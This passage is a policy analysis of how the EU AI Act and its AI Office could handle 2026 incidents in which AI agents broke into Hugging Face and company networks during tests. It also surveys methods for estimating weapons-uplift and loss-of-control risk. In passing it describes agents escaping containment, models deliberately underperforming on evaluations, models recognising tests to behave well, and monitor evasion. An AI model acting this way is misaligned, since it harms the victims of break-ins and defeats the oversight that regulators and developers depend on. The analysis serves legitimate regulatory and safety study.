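Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank CEP, Küsters argues that this exclusion probably puts the most consequential AI security incident to date outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI's research model was unreleased and the test was internal, while the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models they have placed on the market.

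This argument is strong for the research model, and the exemption has a sensible purpose, because a developer could hardly experiment if every unfinished model carried the duties of a finished product. But developers usually run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release and with safeguards switched off, so the exemption would remove the Act's protection when an accident may be most likely.

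The exemption covers activity before release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary from a European association of small technology firms, points out that Sol was available in Europe and that its provider had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that Sol played a secondary part and ran in a special configuration that no customer could use. That might reduce the seriousness of a breach, but Sol was still a released model.

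The same distinction could mean that the exemption covers some of Anthropic's incidents but not others. Its research model was internal, whereas Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both became products. The exemption may depend on whether the model involved was on the market on the day of the run. Anthropic dates the earliest incident to April but has not given a date for each run.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. On this reading, OpenAI should have considered what Sol might do in a hacking test before running one. But the duty falls on the provider of a model on the market, so it is easier to apply to Sol than to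 the model that did most of the damage.

A company might also use a model internally without ever selling it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) questions whether companies can lawfully keep such models outside the Act, and warns them not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". Recital 97 supports this argument. It generally exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. The argument is also weaker for an unreleased agent that is only being tested than for one that writes a company's software every day.

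Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of such testing concerns deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose. Neither company planned such a trial, so an accidental escape probably does not qualify, even though the agents acted in the real world.

The companies may also object that the break-ins happened before the Commission could impose fines. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a weakness in a company's risk assessment or security continued after that date.

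The Commission's best case therefore seems to concern released models and the company's risk assessment, with the unreleased model as evidence of what the assessment missed. A case that depended on treating every pre-release test as regulated conduct would be much riskier. Küsters proposes a more direct solution, in which the Commission clarifies how companies should report serious incidents from testing, through the code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance could lead companies to report, but if the exemption applies, only an amendment to the Act could require them to.

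### What the AI Office can check itself

Almost everything the public knows about these incidents came from the companies. Unlike most of the other victims, Hugging Face noticed the attack without help. The regulator discovered none of the cases.

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also tell companies to take specific measures. The unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people, or about two to seven per company if the code applies to 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters expected. Some companies release several models a year. By early October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

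Documents alone would probably not have revealed Anthropic's incidents. Under the code, the AI Office receives at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If Anthropic's 141,006 runs had formed a single evaluation, five samples would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one of the six break-ins. The AI Office would have needed to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. Random samples help the AI Office check how a company scored a typical run, but to find rare and serious failures it needs access to the full records and software that can search them.

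The AI Office has hired a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to monitor whether AI expands access to CBRN weapons (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio announced in February that it was a member. The others are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing biological tests for the Commission, build new ones where there are gaps, and compare models' results with those of human experts.

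This should let the AI Office check a company's biological test scores without relying on the company. But SecureBio plans to include the Virology Capabilities Test among its tests, and leading models already far outscore experts on it, so another high score would add little. SecureBio's announcement describes only biological work, so it is unclear who will build the chemical tests. SecureBio has also tested models for OpenAI. That experience is valuable, but a regulator that uses the same tests as the companies may miss the same things.

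Loss of control is harder to examine from outside because much of the evidence is in a company's internal systems. The AI Office is therefore considering "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, defines these as assessments in which independent evaluators have extended access, similar to that of an employee, to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on these evaluations in January 2027.

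Embedded evaluators could have asked what OpenAI's internal team saw in May and why nobody stopped the tests in June. They could also examine unreleased models, though the research exemption may limit the Commission's power to require this. The AI Office has not yet decided who would qualify, how long they would stay, what they could see, or when a company could redact their findings. It is also considering independence rules, such as a waiting period before an evaluator can take another role.

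The terms of access can determine what an investigation finds. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the warnings in May and June and most of the following week, when the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own network. An evaluator working for the AI Office would need the right to extend the period under review.

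## The dispute over measuring these risks before harm occurs

An evaluator with full access could establish what a model did and what its developer knew. The AI Office would still have to judge how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, with no past catastrophe of this kind to check that judgement against. Researchers disagree about what a regulator should do in this position. Some would estimate the probability anyway. Others would regulate by capability and give probabilities a secondary role in policy, or none. Still others see the uncertainty as a reason to hold a model back.

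### Estimating a risk step by step

SaferAI, a Paris non-profit in the consortium monitoring CBRN risk for the AI Office, has published a detailed method for estimating such risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by how likely the sequence is to reach its end and by how much harm follows. For deliberate misuse, it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could increase either.

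The modellers choose a scenario, break it into steps, and estimate every quantity for attackers who do not use AI, relying on past cases where they can. They then pick an indicator of what an AI model can do, usually a benchmark, and ask experts to relate it to the scenario. A typical question is how likely an attacker would be to complete a step if a certain benchmark task were the hardest the AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then revises them after discussion with the others. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and combines the values to produce a spread of possible risks.

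Here is a small invented example for a weapons attack with four generic steps.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | With AI, best estimate | With AI, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20% | 40% | 20% to 80% |
| Getting materials | 20% | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Production | 5% | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Use | 25% | 25% | 12.5% to 50% |

Multiplying the best estimates yields a 0.05% chance that an attacker completes all four steps without AI and a 0.2% chance with it. If there were 20 attempts a year without AI and 30 with it, and each success caused 100 casualties, expected casualties would rise from one a year to six.

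Each range in the table runs from half the best estimate to double it. Suppose each has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the errors in the four steps are independent, some will cancel out, and the 90% range for the whole attack's chance of success is about 0.05% to 0.8%. The bottom of that range equals the best estimate without AI. If the experts have misjudged the AI model in general, so that all four errors are in the same direction, the range is 0.0125% to 3.2%. With the same uncertainty about the number of attempts and the casualties per success, expected casualties in the AI scenario range from about 1 to 33 a year if the errors are independent, and from about 0.1 to 384 if they are all in the same direction. A regulator with a limit of ten expected casualties a year could not tell from either range whether the AI model exceeded it.

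A concern is that errors in these estimates may go the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI model that is good at one technical step is likely to be good at others. Allowing for these connections is laborious, since ten quantities form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues identify another shared source of error. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other quantity in the calculation.

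Murray and colleagues still prefer numbers because they are easier to check against experience. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage does not rise, the modellers know the model needs correcting. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. A calculation can also help a regulator choose between safeguards when the total risk cannot be established. In the example, a safeguard that removed all of the AI model's help with production would halve the chance of a successful attack, whatever the true figures for the other steps. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two risk models can produce different estimates of total damage but show that the same intervention would help most.

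The total is much harder to verify. Modellers in other fields can compare their predictions with what happened, but here the purpose is to prevent the events they predict. Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. In one check, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch large mistakes, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with many real attacks to learn from. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), acknowledges that historical data are lacking and that nobody can create realistic enough test conditions.

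The workshop experts also warned that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk, because they count only the scenarios that someone chose to model. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that an AI model is safe.

Modellers reply that they can check parts of a calculation. A laboratory trial like Hong's provides evidence about one step, and Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before the results of such studies come out. Modellers also point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can have been. For example, 20 years without a successful attack would suggest a yearly chance below about 14%, if the chance had stayed constant. That would exclude the most alarming estimates but could not distinguish 1% from 0.01%, and the chance may not stay constant as attackers get better AI models.

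Suitable experts are also hard to find, since one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant danger. SaferAI has therefore experimented with using language models as simulated experts. The models' estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers switched between two similar benchmarks, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because it relies on the same kind of system that it is assessing.

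### Letting capability thresholds decide

Koessler and colleagues share many of these doubts about risk estimates but would still use the estimates to help set capability thresholds. In the example, each percentage point added to the success rate at production adds 0.6 expected casualties a year. If the other best estimates stay the same, expected casualties reach the limit of ten when about 17% of attackers who get as far as production succeed at it. The developer could make that rate its capability threshold and test whether people using the AI model reach it on a harmless substitute task. Its release decision would then depend mainly on a test result, which it can measure much better than the number of future attackers.

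The uncertainty remains, however, because the threshold depends on the estimated number of attempts. If there were 60 attempts a year instead of 30, the threshold should be about 8%. A developer that used the threshold based on 30 attempts and accurately measured a 12% success rate would then release an AI model that exceeded the limit on casualties.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk estimate should inform the threshold but not determine it. They would also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several layers of protection in case one fails. Exceeding a risk limit could lead to something short of a ban, such as requiring the developer to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more thorough tests. This approach is sensible when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, but it gives companies a good deal of discretion.

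A company could choose its capability thresholds by judgement alone, without calculating expected casualties. Koessler and colleagues object that it might then unintentionally accept far more danger from one capability than from another. Expected casualties provide a common unit for comparing a chemical threshold with a biological one.

A company that estimates its own risk has a reason to produce a low figure. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the total.

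Companies know what their AI models can do, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about society's vulnerabilities. In the example, a company could investigate planning and production but would have little basis for choosing between 30 attempts and 60. The AI Office could give all developers the same number of attempts to assume, which would at least make their estimates easier to compare. Koessler and colleagues go further and regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the European code leaves to the developer.

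### What safety benchmarks can support

Both approaches need good tests. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another outside study released by the Joint Research Centre, proposes adding safety benchmarks to the capability benchmarks that would help classify AI models under the AI Act. Safety benchmarks test directly for harmful answers or behaviour, so they might identify a model that has modest general capabilities but is unusually likely to help with an attack.

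To limit costs, Vanschoren proposes starting with a cheap screen for general capabilities and for warning signs of manipulation and loss of control. Developers would run the more expensive tests only on models that passed a capability threshold, showed a warning sign or were intended for a high-risk use.

Vanschoren acknowledges that the benchmarks are not yet mature. One survey lists 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover only a narrow topic, and many use questions written by AI models, and such questions can be unreliable. A broader benchmark, AI Luminate, measures how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal material in 12 categories, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. These failure rates are useful evidence of weak refusals, but they do not show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

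The gap is wider for loss of control. Vanschoren's only example of a benchmark in that category is METR's time horizon, which measures a capability rather than the harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks are meant to reveal. For now, safety benchmarks can give good reason to examine a model more closely, but they are not enough to show that it is safe.

### How much testing to demand

Regulators also have to consider what tests cost. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), published in *Science*, applies the EU's principle of proportionality to AI testing. The principle requires regulators to match their demands to their aims. The paper's authors include staff of the AI Office, METR and SaferAI, but they wrote in a personal capacity, and the Commission has not adopted their views.

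*Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper it summarizes, describes a three-step framework. The first step is to judge whether a test is suitable, that is, whether it gives meaningful information about the risk. The burden to weigh against that information includes computing power, development work and disruption to a model's release.

A more expensive test can be more proportionate if it reveals more. A laboratory trial would cost much more than another run of the Virology Capabilities Test, but its results could change a decision, while another run would reveal little. A test for loss of control might fail to measure the risk, however much is spent on it, if the model recognises the test and behaves well.

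### The case against using probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Parts of their argument also apply to weapons uplift, which the essay does not address.

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing sufficiently similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to use a well-tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is to use the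 forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a guess.

These guesses vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or higher, at least 100 times the estimates from the least worried quarter of superforecasters.

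A forecaster's record on other questions is of little help in judging their estimates of very rare events, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize errors about such events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same figures but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that the first was better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

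Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess reasonable people can reject is not good enough. They oppose restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

A policy can be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack would cost $10 billion. A reporting duty that costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack by a tenth is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.1%. Delaying releases, which costs $500 million a year and halves the chance, is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. If estimates of the yearly chance run from 0.2% to 12%, the regulator can justify the reporting duty without deciding which estimate is right, but it cannot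 do the same for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is stricter, because the duty would also have to be useful if the chance were almost zero, perhaps by exposing ordinary security faults.

Their scepticism also counts against their recommendations. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident in their claims that restrictions on development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A policy that works well when the risk is negligible may be badly inadequate when it is high. A regulator that lets a company release a model is also relying on a view of the risk, even if it has no numerical estimate.

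Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This argument is strong against proposals for a permanent ban, or for forbidding developers to publish their models' parameters. It is much weaker against a duty to run tests or report incidents, because such a duty restricts freedom little and could supply the missing evidence.

Uplift estimates are less vulnerable to this criticism than extinction forecasts because researchers can measure some of the steps involved. Experts predicted the results of the Hong trial poorly, which is a reason to distrust expert judgement about the steps researchers can't measure. But the trial also showed that the experts were wrong, and extinction forecasts have no comparable test.

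Analysts can also assess uncertainty without using probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and accepts that experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available. But Lohn argues that policymakers do not have to ask for those assessments as probabilities. Lohn is also one of Jackson's co-authors, so researchers can be interested in quantitative modelling and still doubt headline probabilities.

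### Treating uncertainty as a reason for caution

Others see the lack of evidence as a reason for caution. Under the precautionary principle, as described in Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), people should avoid an action that may cause severe public harm if scientific certainty is lacking. Teichmann focuses mainly on the Act's rules on AI systems and sees the principle in its outright bans, such as the ban on social scoring. The European code also refers to the principle in a recital on general-purpose models, and Anthropic's "cannot rule out" standard rests on similar reasoning.

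The case for precaution is strongest when one kind of mistake is much harder to correct than the other. If a company delays a model that is safe, it loses money and time but can still release the model later. It cannot recall every copy of a dangerous model's parameters after publishing them, and nobody can undo an epidemic. Waiting for better evidence may therefore be worthwhile even if no one can estimate the probability of the harm.

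Caution can also cause harm, because filters that stop an attacker may also stop a vaccine researcher, and a delayed model cannot help people defend themselves against attacks. A principle that ruled out any action that might cause severe harm could forbid both releasing a model and withholding it. A developer would also be unable to satisfy the regulator, because no test can prove that a model is harmless.

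A more moderate version avoids this problem by requiring a plausible route to severe harm and limiting the response to what is proportionate. Teichmann reads the AI Act as combining precaution and proportionality in a similar way. Teichmann argues that providers of permitted high-risk systems must keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A regulator applying the moderate version still needs at least a rough estimate of the risk, because it has to judge how plausible and how severe the harm is.

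A cautious regulator can also use a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while a rougher estimate may be enough for choosing between safeguards. In the weapons example, this regulator would compare its limit of ten casualties with the upper estimate of 33 rather than the central estimate of six, and require more safeguards. The developer could then try to narrow the range with better evidence.

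### Uncertainty inside the legal definition

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act has built this uncertainty into the law through the term "systemic risk", which works less as a measurable threshold than as a stand-in for what regulators do not know. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread from one institution to others, as in the well-documented crisis of 2008. In the AI Act, it also covers the effects that general-purpose models might have on society, which are mostly speculative.

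Carey also criticizes the Act for leaving providers to settle much of what systemic risk means in practice, and for separating models from the AI systems that firms build with them. Because of that separation, a danger that appears only in a finished system may escape proper oversight unless the system belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories. This gap matters for loss of control because the danger can depend on the permissions a customer gives a model after buying it. Carey still thinks general-purpose models need regulation.

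A flexible definition can cover dangerous abilities that legislators could not have listed in 2024, and requiring providers to write down their own estimates gives the regulator something to challenge. These are good reasons to leave the methods of assessment open, but weaker reasons to let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislators can decide how many casualties a society will tolerate without waiting for better tests, because that is not a scientific question.

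### Why numerical limits work better for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation also set limits on events too rare to observe directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, which AI risk modellers have borrowed. Fault trees trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while event trees trace the possible outcomes of one failure. Nuclear analysts also use expert judgement where they lack data.

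The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is equally impossible to test directly. An aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, and three times that long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit.

Engineers get around this by measuring how often each part fails. Suppose an aircraft has two systems for the same job, and each fails in one flight-hour in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if a shared fault, such as a bad batch of wiring, disables both once in ten million hours, the true rate is about 1,000 times higher. The calculation therefore depends on knowing how the parts are connected as well as how often each fails.

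Aircraft parts have defined jobs, and manufacturers can test large numbers of them and record how they perform in service. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Its makers cannot list all the ways it might fail, because people use it for so many purposes, and a new version may behave differently from the last. Unlike worn parts, attackers also change their methods when a safeguard stops them. A regulator that copied the aviation limit would have a precise number but no reliable way to tell whether a company had met it.

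Even good data do not determine how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A limit's strictness also depends on how many hazards it covers. American space regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three launch hazards, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which hardly changed the overall strictness. If the AI Office set separate limits for chemical and biological weapons, it would have to make each one stricter than a combined limit to allow the same total risk.

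### Why loss of control is the harder case

Researchers are further apart on loss of control than on weapons uplift, because they have less evidence for almost every part of the calculation.

| What an estimate needs | Weapons uplift | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without AI | A small number of past attacks and attempts | No equivalent |
| Number of attempts | Intelligence about possible attackers | How often a model would try, which varies greatly between tests |
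| Chance of success | Laboratory trials and written tests | Capability tests and drills |
| Size of the harm | Past attacks and epidemics | Small incidents only |

Weapons uplift is a quantity that researchers can try to measure. In a January 2026 position paper, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose making uplift a core measure of AI safety, measured against what people can do with conventional tools. Much of the remaining dispute over uplift is about how precise the estimates need to be. For loss of control, researchers also disagree about whether a meaningful estimate is possible.

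Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for loss of control because these scenarios also have an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline risk without AI for comparison. Another difficulty is that the actor is the AI model itself. Claude Mythos 5's attack rate, for example, varied widely between test settings, so a modeller would need to know which setting resembled ordinary use before using any of those rates in a calculation.

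It may be better to leave out the attack rate and estimate how likely a company would be to stop a model that tried to escape. The monitor-evasion tests and staff drills discussed earlier could supply that estimate. A precautionary regulator could assume that an attempt will happen, and a supporter of capability thresholds could set one at the point where the monitor starts to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would have less force because the estimate would rest on repeated observations. The estimate would show whether a company's defences were getting better or worse, though not the total risk.

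The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about attempts in real conditions. Anthropic's six break-ins amount to about one for every 23,500 test runs it searched. In Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example, astronomers can use small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur because they understand how the two are related. But nobody knows whether a catastrophic loss of control would be ten times or ten million times rarer than a minor break-in. Reports of harmless incidents would help researchers measure how often small failures occur, but estimating the frequency of catastrophic ones would also require a tested theory of how small failures become large.
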